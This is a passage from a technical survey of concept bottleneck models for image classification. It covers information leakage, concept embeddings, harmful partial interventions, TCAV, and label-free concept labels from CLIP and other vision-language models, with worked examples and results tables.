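| Embedding with a probability | (1.25, 1.5) and 0.75 | Several numbers per concept, which change from photograph to photograph | Only the probability |

Hard values are the easiest to read, but they discard the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99. They also make joint training harder. A tiny change to a score usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the species loss provides no gradient for training the encoder.

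Probabilities keep the encoder's uncertainty, which is useful when a wing is half hidden. Logits give the task predictor an even wider range of values to use. For example, logits of 6 and 10 both give a probability that a reader sees as 1.00 at two decimals, but a linear task predictor treats them as four units apart.

An embedding gives the task predictor the most information but is the hardest representation for a reader to interpret. Barbiero and colleagues point out that no single entry in the vector has a clear meaning. A reader would learn nothing about the bird from a rule such as "the third entry for yellow is below −3", even though the rule is exact.

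### How an accurate concept score can reveal the species

Suppose species A and species B have the same concept labels, including red wings. An encoder scores "red wing" at 0.95 on photographs of A and at 0.75 on photographs of B. With a threshold of 0.5, the concept counts as present in both, which matches the labels, so concept accuracy is perfect. A task predictor can still tell the species apart by the sign of 100 × (score − 0.85), which is +10 for A and −10 for B.

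Now a birdwatcher looks at a photograph of B, sees that the wing is red, and sets the score to 1.0. The task predictor computes +15 and predicts A, so the accurate correction turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Joint training encourages gaps of this kind. The concept loss on a photograph of B is −ln 0.75 = 0.288, compared with 0.051 if the score were 0.95. Averaged over equal numbers of both species, the gap adds 0.118 to the concept loss. But it also means the species loss can fall from 0.693, the loss from guessing between two species, almost to zero. Even with λ = 1, this decrease is several times the increase in concept loss.

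In sequential training, the species loss cannot create a gap between the two species' concept scores. A gap may still exist, for instance because B's red is duller, and the task predictor can learn to use it. An independently trained task predictor learns from labels that are 1 for both species, so it does not learn to associate 0.95 with one species and 0.75 with the other.

Researchers describe leakage with mutual information, I(U; V), which is the amount by which knowing V reduces uncertainty about U, measured by entropy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage. Let C_i be the label of concept i, Ĉ_i the encoder's representation of that concept, and Y the task label.

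- Concept-task leakage means that I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y), so the representation gives more information about the task label than the concept label does.
- Interconcept leakage means that I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), so the representation of one concept gives more information about another concept than the first concept's label does.

In the example, the "red wing" label is 1 for both species, so it gives no information about which one is present and I(C_i; Y) = 0. The encoder's score identifies the species, so I(Ĉ_i; Y) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Interconcept leakage would occur if the encoder gave "red wing" 0.95 on birds with hooked beaks and 0.75 on birds with straight ones, even though the wing and beak labels were unrelated. Correcting the wing score would then also change the beak information the task predictor receives.

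Both definitions measure leakage against the concept labels. In the bird data, class-level labels carry information about the species, so I(C_i; Y) is already high. If an encoder recognises the species and reports the belly colour of a bird whose belly is out of view, it matches the label perfectly, and neither definition counts this as leakage. Detecting it requires instance-level labels, which Saralajew and colleagues used.

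### Concept embeddings

In 2022 Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced Concept Embedding Models. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the photograph, one for the concept being present (e⁺) and one for its being absent (e⁻). It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

e = p·e⁺ + (1 − p)·e⁻.

Researchers call e a concept embedding. A concept direction is the same for every input, whereas e⁺ and e⁻ differ from photograph to photograph.

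For a photograph of B, let "red wing" have e⁺ = (2, 1), e⁻ = (−1, 3) and p = 0.75. The task predictor receives 0.75 × (2, 1) + 0.25 × (−1, 3) = (1.25, 1.5). When the birdwatcher confirms the red wing, p becomes 1 and the task predictor receives (2, 1). For a photograph of A, e⁺ might be (2, −1). The sign of the second entry still separates the species after the correction, so confirming the red wing no longer makes the task predictor mistake B for A.

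This solves the problem by keeping the leaked information where a correction does not overwrite it. But if the network makes e⁺ and e⁻ almost the same, changing p has almost no effect, and the species prediction stays the same whatever the birdwatcher enters. Concept Embedding Models reduce this risk with a training step called RandInt, which gives each predicted concept a 0.25 probability of being replaced by its true value. In Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 tests on bird data with only 22 concepts, correcting concepts made embedding models more accurate if they were trained with RandInt, but did not help otherwise.

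The gain in accuracy can be large. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the bird data, a joint model with probabilities reached 70.8% accuracy in identifying species, while a later version of the embedding model, designed to respond better to corrections, reached 75.9%. On the animal data, the embedding model reached 88.4%, only 0.9 points below a classifier without concepts. But with 112 concepts and 16 numbers for each, the usual size in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, the task predictor receives 1,792 numbers that a reader cannot interpret.

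Barbiero and colleagues designed the Deep Concept Reasoner to produce readable explanations from such vectors. For every class, two small networks take each concept embedding as input. One determines whether the concept is relevant and the other whether it should be negated, which yields a rule such as "yellow and not round" for a banana. The model then evaluates the rule on the concept probabilities instead of the embeddings. Its area under the curve was up to about 25% higher than that of readable models that used only the probabilities. On artificial tasks with known rules, it recovered those rules almost exactly.

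Its weakness is that the rule can change from one photograph to the next. Suppose the model must distinguish species A from species B. The networks could use information hidden in the embeddings to make the rule for B "red wing" on photographs of B and "not red wing" on photographs of A. Each rule would look sensible by itself, but the answer would depend on which rule the networks produced. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour over all inputs may not be directly interpretable.

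### Early findings, and remedies that remove the extra information

Two studies from 2021 made leakage a standard concern. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a task predictor can extract information about other concepts or the task from concept probabilities and logits. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to find that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying on the features the concept describes. They also found that joint and sequential training let in more unintended information than independent training. In 2026, encoders built by Saralajew and colleagues often scored wing and tail concepts from the bird's head, which suggests that accurate scores can still come from the wrong part of the image.

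Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed hard concepts in 2022 as a remedy for leakage. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025), the model uses the encoder's probability for each concept as the chance of drawing a 1. It draws the concept vector several times, gives the task predictor only the resulting zeros and ones, and averages the predictions.

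Drawing values at random does not close the gap completely. If the task predictor learns from such draws, a 1 for "red wing" comes from species A with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.75) = 0.56, and a 0 comes from A with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.17. For a photograph of B, the average over many draws gives A a probability of 0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.17 = 0.46, so the model answers B. For a photograph of A, the average is 0.54, so the model answers A. If the birdwatcher corrects B's wing to 1, the probability of A rises to 0.56 and the model wrongly answers A, as before.

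Rounding at 0.5 prevents this leakage, because both species then always produce a 1. An encoder could still reveal the species by scoring B's red wing below 0.5, but that would be a concept error and would lower concept accuracy. Training the task predictor on true labels also prevents the leakage. A developer who chooses hard values should therefore check how the model produces them and what the task predictor was trained on.

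Havasi and colleagues also proposed a model that predicts the concepts one after another, and a model with a side channel, a separate path from the input to the task predictor. According to Galliamov and colleagues, the side channel makes corrections less effective, and predicting concepts in sequence makes them harder to separate.

To measure leakage, Galliamov and colleagues used two scores from a 2023 paper. The oracle impurity score measures unwanted information within individual concepts, and the niche impurity score measures information spread across the whole set. Lower is better for both. Their results on the bird data include these:

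| Model | Concepts right | Species right | Oracle impurity | Niche impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard values, independent | 95.6% | 64.4% | 3.77 | 65.2 |
| Probabilities, joint | 95.6% | 70.8% | 4.69 | 66.3 |
| Concepts predicted in sequence | 95.6% | 76.1% | 3.90 | 62.3 |
| Concept embeddings | 95.4% | 75.9% | 8.74 | 75.4 |

Concept accuracy is almost the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell which model leaks. The embeddings have by far the highest impurity. Surprisingly, the sequential model has the best species accuracy and low impurity, which suggests that accuracy does not always require leakage. Part of its advantage may come from the class-level labels, since concepts that follow a fixed pattern within each species are easy to predict from one another.

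Leakage rises when useful concepts are missing. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the concepts that mattered most for predicting the species, the joint model's oracle impurity rose from 4.69 to 16.29, and even the hard independent model's rose from 3.77 to 14.27.

Their remedy adds a training penalty on I(X; C), the information the concept scores hold about the photograph, while the other loss terms reward information about the species. On the joint bird model, this reduced oracle impurity to about 2.0 and raised species accuracy to 72.7%. With the best half of the concepts missing, however, impurity only fell from 16.29 to about 13.3.

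The remedy's results are also less consistent than they claim. On the animal data, one of their two versions of the penalty lowered class accuracy in four of the seven kinds of model they tested. Their explanation has a problem too, because ordinary bottleneck models retained less information about the photograph than the penalised ones, although the penalty should remove such information. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful details along with irrelevant ones. That may be true, but then the total amount of information a model retains would be a poor guide to how much it leaks.

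### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal when the concepts are incomplete, meaning that the input contains information about the task label that even perfectly accurate concepts would miss (I(Y; X | C) is well above zero). For instance, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if its concepts don't include "scales". He treats incompleteness as the normal case because people rarely know every relevant concept beforehand.

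He calls leakage benign when each concept's representation splits into a part C̄_i, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder R_i, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the remainders together. Two conditions must hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain all the information about the task that the photograph provides and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), where "−i" means all concepts except i. The part that a correction overwrites contributes as much as the true concept would.

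To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, he adds a loss called L_int, which is the species loss computed with every concept set to its true value and the remainders left unchanged. For the best possible task predictor, this loss equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once C and R are known. Training cannot change the first term, so lowering the loss has to raise the second, as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes localisation. To support that assumption, he hypothesises that training favours simple solutions and that using the corrected concept directly is simpler than storing a second copy of it elsewhere.

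His main test used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independent bottleneck model with only these concepts identified 47.6% of species. A hybrid model with the same 22 concept units plus 500 unnamed free units, trained with L_int, identified 73.3%. Its concept predictions were almost as good as the independent model's, with an area under the curve of 93.7% against 93.9%. Its accuracy rose further as he corrected concepts, but the same hybrid trained without L_int did not improve. Hybrids with few free units improved with corrections even without L_int.

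He also trained an ordinary classifier with L_int and no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its units with concept labels during training. The units still tracked the concepts, with an average area under the curve of 80.8%. This is good evidence that L_int encourages localisation, although these units were much worse at detecting concepts than units trained on labels.

The argument that incomplete concepts limit accuracy is sound, and a gap of 26 points is a strong reason to give a model another source of information. The argument that leakage does not make a model harder to interpret is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga says that when concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. A strict bottleneck model with 22 concepts cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species,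 but its 22 scores determine its prediction, so a reader can trace the prediction back to them. In the hybrid, 500 other numbers also affect the prediction, so it is no longer a concept bottleneck model in the sense used here.

He also compared the task predictors by listing the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five on average, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points, which shared 4.45. The hybrid therefore gives its largest weights to mostly the same named concepts as the independent model. The comparison does not show how much the free units contribute together, because many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. For example, 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25, while five weights of 2 add up to 10. The free units' combined influence must be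 considerable, since they account for most of the difference between 47.6% and 73.3%.

He also made the corrections with class-level labels, so the gains from them are probably optimistic, like those of Koh and colleagues.

Even with these reservations, his experiments support keeping any extra information a model needs in separate units. On animal data with only 9 of 85 concepts, joint models with one probability per concept became less accurate as he corrected the concepts, even with L_int, because each correction overwrote information that the model was using. Corrections cannot erase information held in separate units, and switching those units off shows how much accuracy depends on them.

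### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int prepares a model for the case where every concept is correct, but a person shown 112 concepts is more likely to correct three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts are corrected. The paper partly corrects an earlier position of Espinosa Zarlenga, one of its co-authors.

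They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average task loss after the correction minus the average loss before it. Endpoint harm is the harm from correcting every concept, and partial harm is the harm from correcting only some. They prove that harm can be large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds approximately.

The proof uses a small artificial example. A named concept C and an unnamed factor U are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target can be a formula such as Y = C + 3U. The encoder predicts C wrongly 10% of the time. A free unit stores 1 if the predicted concept and U differ and 0 if they match, and the task predictor works out U from the free unit and the predicted concept.

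Suppose C = 1 and U = 1, so Y = 4, and the encoder wrongly predicts 0 for C. The free unit stores 1 because the predicted C differs from U. The task predictor infers that U = 1 and answers 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by 1. If someone then corrects the concept to 1, the free unit still stores 1, so the task predictor infers that U = 0 and answers 1, which is off by 3. Over all cases, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. This happens because the free unit holds information about U only relative to the encoder's original prediction.

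The theorem is correct, but its heading, which describes interventions as "arbitrarily harmful", overstates its scope. At an error rate p of 10%, the free unit lacks about 47% of the information required for sufficiency. As p shrinks, sufficiency comes closer to holding exactly, and the harm stays large only because the proof uses an ever larger weight on U, which also increases the scale of Y. Relative to the variance of Y, the harm in this example is at most 4p, so it goes to zero as p does.

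Training with L_int would also favour a different solution, in which the free unit stores U itself, because the error after a correction would then be zero. The theorem is a concrete example of Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier point that no property of the concept representations can guarantee useful corrections on its own, because the task predictor also matters.

Experiments by Verghese and colleagues give more evidence about partial corrections. They first used artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. Without any extra loss, 84% of the possible orders for correcting the five concepts passed through a harmful state. They then trained hybrid models with 32 free units each on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Unlike Espinosa Zarlenga, they used instance-level labels.

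On the bird dataset, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 in models trained without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with it. But even with L_int, 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a state that was worse than making no correction. To prevent this, Verghese and colleagues added a loss called L_mono. During training, the program corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and adds a penalty equal to any rise in species loss caused by the last correction. The penalty can change only the free units and the task predictor, not the concept scores. With both losses, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

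These percentages exaggerate the problem, because an order counted as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001. The largest partial harm averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone, which would lower a probability of 0.700 for the correct species to about 0.696. L_mono reduced it to 0.0004. But each figure is an average over all test photographs, and a small average can hide a large error on one of them. A radiologist needs to know how often an accurate correction turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. A developer can count such cases by simulating one, two or five corrections on held-out images.

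If correcting 50 concepts improves the loss by only 0.0019, the corrections are safe but almost useless, and the model probably relies mostly on the free units. L_int also raised the average squared error of the concept scores from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding L_mono reduced it only to 0.146.

Verghese and colleagues think partial corrections cause harm because they create combinations of concept scores that were absent from the task predictor's training data. For example, a person may confirm a red wing while the score for a red tail, which usually occurs with it, stays low. Hoffmann and colleagues address this by letting one correction update the other scores. Their method treats the logits as draws from a joint normal distribution, whose covariances reflect which concepts tend to occur together. If "red wing" has a logit of 0.5 and "red tail" has a logit of −0.4, with variances of 1 and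 a covariance of 0.8, confirming the wing might raise its logit to 2.94, a probability of 0.95. The tail's logit then becomes −0.4 + 0.8 × (2.94 − 0.5) = 1.55, and its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.82.

Hoffmann and colleagues added this step to a trained bird model without changing the rest of it. This took about 12 minutes of training, compared with two hours for the original model. Species accuracy before any corrections rose from 67.4% to 68.4%, and average accuracy over a full series of corrections rose from 95.5% to 96.8%. They tested the method only on the bird data, with class-level labels, which give every image of a species the same concepts. With instance-level labels, the concepts would be less closely linked, and correcting the wing would help less in predicting the tail.

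## Getting concept labels from example sets and vision-language models

Every encoder described so far learned from images that people had labelled with concepts, but most projects have no such labels. A developer who can name the concepts but cannot pay to label every image can collect a few dozen example images per concept, label only part of the training set, or get labels from another model trained on images and text. All three options reuse what an existing network has learned, so they also inherit its gaps and mistakes.

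### A concept direction from a few dozen pictures

Kim and colleagues represent concepts as directions called concept activation vectors, which need very few labels. Each vector comes from a linear classifier that separates pictures of the concept from random pictures, and neither set has to come from the network's training data. One test used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine.

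They use such a direction in a test called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). For one photograph, the test measures whether the score for a class would rise if the embedding moved a tiny step along the concept direction. This sensitivity is

S = ∇h(e) · v,

where e is the embedding, v is the concept direction and h(e) is the logit of the class. The gradient ∇h(e) lists how steeply the logit rises with each entry of e. Suppose the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8) and the zebra logit has the gradient (0.5, −0.2) at one photograph. Then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. At another photograph the gradient might be (0.2, −0.4), which gives −0.20.

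The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 40 of 50 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so 40 barely positive values give the same score as 40 large positive ones.

Any set of pictures produces a direction, because a linear classifier will find some boundary between two groups. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. This check removed a misleading result in which "dotted" had scored high for zebras at one layer of an image classifier. But a concept can pass without being important. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across 500 runs, their average has a standard error of about 0.0045,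 so even an average of 0.52 would pass easily.

The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where high accuracy meant that the network had relied on the image rather than the caption. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed these results. Fifty online workers who looked at saliency maps for the same kind of network correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

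A direction learned from example pictures represents whatever those pictures have in common, which may be more than the analyst intended. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, and the top three were pinstripes. A "chief executive" direction that partly represents suits would give a misleading TCAV score for any class in which people wear suits.

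TCAV can still reveal behavior worth investigating. In a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the score for one kind of aneurysm was fairly high for grade 1, although these aneurysms are more typical of grade 2. The network often graded mild cases as grade 2, and a doctor who reviewed the result said she would want the network to give the aneurysms less weight. Ghorbani and colleagues later used TCAV scores to rank clusters they had found without labels.

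The same linear classifiers can serve as a concept encoder, with one classifier for each entry of the concept vector. Schwalbe lists variants that use regression instead, for concepts that vary by degree. These encoders depend on what the network has already learned, and Koh and colleagues' linear probes were much less accurate than a trained bottleneck. Small example sets also make the errors hard to measure. Kim and colleagues tested their classifiers on held-out sets a third the size of the training sets. With 30 striped and 30 random pictures, that leaves 15 for testing, so each mistake changes the measured accuracy by almost 7 percentage points.

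### Labelling part of the training set

The layer affects how well a linear classifier can detect a concept. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for people and objects improved in later layers. An encoder that reads every concept from the same layer will therefore detect some concepts poorly.

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, choose the layer separately for each concept and need concept labels for only some of the training images. Their method works as follows:

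1. Pass all the training images through the trained network and record the embeddings at every layer.
2. At each layer, fit a predictor for each concept by semi-supervised learning, which uses the labelled embeddings together with the unlabelled ones. The unlabelled embeddings help because they show how the data are distributed.
3. For each concept, keep the predictor from the layer with the lowest error. If "red wing" has an error of 4% at layer 2 and 9% at layer 5, and "hooked beak" has 15% and 6%, the encoder reads the wing from layer 2 and the beak from layer 5.
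4. Predict the concepts of all the training images, and fit a decision tree or a logistic regression that maps them to the network's own outputs.

The last step makes the result a readable imitation of the network, including its mistakes. The method also handles concepts with several possible values. A single "shape" concept takes only one value per picture, whereas separate yes-or-no classifiers for "square" and "circle" can both output yes.

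Kazhdan and colleagues used 100 labelled images of simple computer-drawn shapes and 15 labelled photographs of each bird species. They report that, in one of the two case studies, they could use the extracted concept information to improve the network's accuracy by over 14% with 30% of the concepts.

The shapes experiment used impressively few labelled examples, but the bird experiment used 15 photographs for each of 200 species. That makes 3,000 photographs, about half the training set, and labelling them with 112 attributes would take 336,000 judgements. The researchers also used the class-level labels from Koh's group, which are the same for every photograph of a species. One labelled photograph per species would have contained the same concept information as 15, so we learn little from the bird experiment about how many instance-level labels the method needs.

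### Concept directions from other datasets and from text

When the training images have no concept labels, the concepts can come from other sources. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck model by assembling a bank of concept directions, scoring each image along each direction, and training a simple task predictor on the scores. The examples used to find a direction may come from another dataset. For instance, a texture dataset can supply the concept "striped" for an animal classifier, as long as the texture images pass through the same network, because a direction is only meaningful in the embedding space where it was found.

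Researchers can also obtain concept directions from written descriptions, using a model trained on images and text. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. Because the two encoders share an embedding space, the text embedding of "red wing" can serve as a concept direction without any example pictures.

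Cosine similarity measures how well a picture matches a text. It is the dot product used for concept directions, divided by the lengths of both vectors. Suppose a photograph has the embedding (3, 4), "red wing" has (4, 3) and "hooked beak" has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, so the photograph's similarity to "red wing" is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0.96, and its similarity to "hooked beak" is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3)/25 = 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and their similarities differ much less from one text to another.

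Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that they can convert any network into a concept bottleneck model without sacrificing performance. This claim depends partly on a variant that *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes, in which the task predictor receives the original embedding alongside the concept scores. The variant keeps the accuracy, but its predictions no longer depend only on the concept scores. A 2026 successor, *Concepts from Representations*, first finds the concepts in the network's embeddings, then uses a multimodal language model to name and score them.

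### Training a concept layer against CLIP's scores

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen et al., 2023) extends this approach. It uses CLIP only during training, so the finished encoder can run on a different network, called the backbone. The procedure has four steps.

The developer first asks a language model for a list of concepts, then filters out unsuitable ones. Oikarinen's group gave GPT-3 the class names and asked for descriptions of each. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a similar procedure for chest x-rays, with GPT-4o and a medical version of CLIP. It drops any concept that is longer than 50 characters, has a similarity above 0.9 to a class name or another concept, or has a similarity below 0.2 to every training image. The second rule matters most for interpretation, because a concept that repeats the class name does not help explain a prediction.

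In the second step, the program computes the backbone's embedding of every training image and CLIP's similarity between every image and every concept. With 6,000 photographs and 450 concepts, the similarities form a table of 2.7 million target scores, each of which would otherwise need a human judgement.

The third step fits a weight matrix W_c that turns a backbone embedding z into concept scores W_c z. Training makes each concept's scores follow the corresponding column of CLIP's table. To measure agreement, the procedure subtracts the mean from each set of scores, divides by the standard deviation, cubes every value and takes the cosine similarity, according to *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (Uddin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the procedure to sort pictures into new categories. Cubing gives most of the weight to clear cases. A photograph two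 standard deviations above the mean counts as 8, while a photograph 0.5 standard deviations above counts as 0.125. Uddin and colleagues then discard every concept whose agreement on validation images is 0.35 or less, which leaves 453 concepts for the birds.

Finally, the developer trains a linear task predictor on the concept scores and class labels, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero so that each class depends on few concepts.

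This last filter removes concepts that the backbone cannot reproduce, for example because it has learned to ignore colour. The filter doesn't check whether CLIP's scores are correct. If CLIP gives high scores for "red wing" to every bird photographed at sunset and the backbone can detect sunsets, the concept passes.

Standardising the scores has a related weakness. It keeps only how well each photograph matches a text relative to the others, so a concept that is absent from all of them still gets "high" and "low" images. The chest x-ray procedure has the same problem because it converts similarities into yes-or-no labels by splitting them into two clusters. If the similarities are 0.21, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.28, the split marks the last two x-rays as showing the finding, whether or not any patient has it.

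### How well these labels agree with human labels

"Label-free" means only that no human concept labels are used. The task predictor still learns from class labels, and *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) points out that the language model needs the class names to propose concepts. The concept labels are scores from CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote, and nobody has checked these scores for the task.

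*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) did check such labels against human ones, on three datasets. These were computer-drawn shapes with 42 concepts such as colours and sizes, the celebrity faces of CelebA with 39 attributes besides the gender label that the models had to predict, and the birds with the usual 112 concepts. Every model received the human-made concept list, so the models did not have to generate sensible concepts themselves. The labels came from CLIP, from the object detector Grounding DINO, which finds the image region that matches a phrase, and from a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. Precision is the share of "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of truly present concepts that the model found.

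| Source of labels | Shapes: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No source is reliable on all three datasets. The poor results on the shapes dataset are the most surprising because its concepts are basic colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-drawn scenes differ too much from the pictures these models were trained on. A developer with unusual images, such as microscope slides or x-rays, may face the same problem.

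The CLIP figures probably overstate how well CLIP would perform in a label-free pipeline. CLIP returns similarities instead of yes-or-no answers, so Debole and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each concept on CLIP's embeddings and used its predictions. Fitting these regressions requires known concept values, which a label-free pipeline doesn't have.

The high figures for the birds need caution for a different reason. The 112 bird concepts come with class-level labels, which match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Grounding DINO's figures imply much closer agreement with the class-level labels, although it is hard to see how a detector could find a belly colour in a photograph where the belly is hidden. Information about the species may have influenced its results. LLaVA certainly had this information, because the prompt stated the class of the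 picture before asking about the concept. A model given the species can answer from general knowledge about birds, and such answers count as correct when scored against class-level labels.

Debole and colleagues then trained complete concept models on these labels. They measured each model's class predictions with the F1 score and its concept predictions with the area under the curve. The table compares a bottleneck trained on human labels with a label-free one trained on CLIP's scores.

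| Dataset | Human labels: class F1 / concept AUC | CLIP's scores: class F1 / concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 |
| Faces | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 |
| Birds | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 |

The class predictions are about equally good, but the label-free model's concepts are far worse. Random scores should give about 0.5, and Debole and colleagues do not explain why so many models fall below that. The numbers are therefore more reliable as a ranking than as exact measurements. The ranking is clear, since the model with human labels had the best concepts on every dataset. A model trained on Grounding DINO's bird labels came closest, with 0.79.

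On the face images, the label-free model predicted gender better than the model with human labels even though its concepts were worse, which suggests leakage. To measure it, Debole and colleagues sorted the concepts from least to most related to gender. They trained one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values, and recorded how much better the second did as they added concepts. The resulting leakage score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for the model with human labels, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.92 for the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels.

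These tests used the human concept list, but real label-free pipelines also depend on the language model's list. Debole and colleagues found strange entries in the published lists for the birds, even after filtering. Oikarinen's list includes "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a diamond, and several lists include birdsong, which no photograph can show. A concept that no image can show is worse than a mislabelled one because it has no correct label.

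The three labelling models were small or a few years old in 2025, and Debole and colleagues expect larger ones to do better but need more computation. A result from 2026 supports this for one easy concept. Xiang and colleagues used a newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to describe unlabelled pictures. They scored each description by how well CLIP could match it to its own picture among others, and trained the model to prefer the better descriptions. The method needs no class names. On photographs of skin lesions, the resulting concepts picked out the coloured calibration patches that often appear beside benign lesions, with a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%. Removing the affected training images and retraining reduced the error rate that the patches caused on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%. Coloured patches are much easier to recognise than medical signs, so the result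 doesn't show that the method would label bone spurs equally well.

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) describes a way to convert frozen image classifiers into concept bottleneck models without CLIP or human concept labels. Sammani and colleagues report better accuracy than CLIP-based models that learn from class labels, but this is accuracy at predicting classes, which was a poor guide to the quality of the concepts in Debole's experiments.

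### Why random words can work as concepts

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* how a label-free model can be accurate with bad concepts. They replaced the concept list with random strings such as "yeoxs" in one test and with terms from Roman law in another. Linear models still correctly classified over 85% of the images in ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

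The concept layer computes W_c z from the embedding z, and the task predictor multiplies the result by a second matrix, W_f. The product W_f W_c is a single matrix W, so the whole model computes Wz, as an ordinary linear classifier would. Suppose z = (z₁, z₂) and the best score for some species is 2z₁. If "red wing" has the score z₁ + z₂ and "hooked beak" has the score z₁ − z₂, the task predictor adds the two and gets 2z₁. If the concepts are instead two random strings with the scores z₁ + 2z₂ and z₂, it takes twice the first minus four times the second and again gets 2z₁. The species prediction is the same, but the explanation now consists of meaningless strings.

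The cancellation is exact only when the concept directions cover every part of the embedding that the classifier needs. Three concepts would not do this for 200 species, so the choice of concepts would affect accuracy, but typical label-free models have hundreds of concepts. Uddin and colleagues note that their models have more concepts than classes on every dataset, so the size of the bottleneck imposes no restriction and only the fit to CLIP's scores ties a concept to its name. High species accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concept scores are right, although they may be, since "red wing" may still follow CLIP's judgement faithfully.

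It also helps explain the bird results of Debole and colleagues. The backbone had already learned to classify the 200 species, and a linear predictor could recover the species from almost any set of scores computed from its embeddings. The one model they tested without such a backbone reached an F1 score of only 0.27 on the birds.

Tapli and colleagues propose making the concept encoder non-linear by replacing negative values with zero between two linear layers, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. On ImageNet100, their model reached 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts and about 60% with random words, where guessing would give 1%. Accuracy is therefore somewhat informative about the concept list, but the model still gets most of its information from something other than the concepts' meaning. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their models need further study for leakage.

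They also offer a test of a concept list that requires no training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest similarity, convert the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1, and compute the entropy. A low entropy means that a few concepts match the image much better than the rest. The exponential of the entropy is easier to read, because it gives the number of equally likely concepts that would produce the same value:

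| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 39 | 74 |
| Roman law terms | 90 | 89 |
| Random strings | 96 | 95 |

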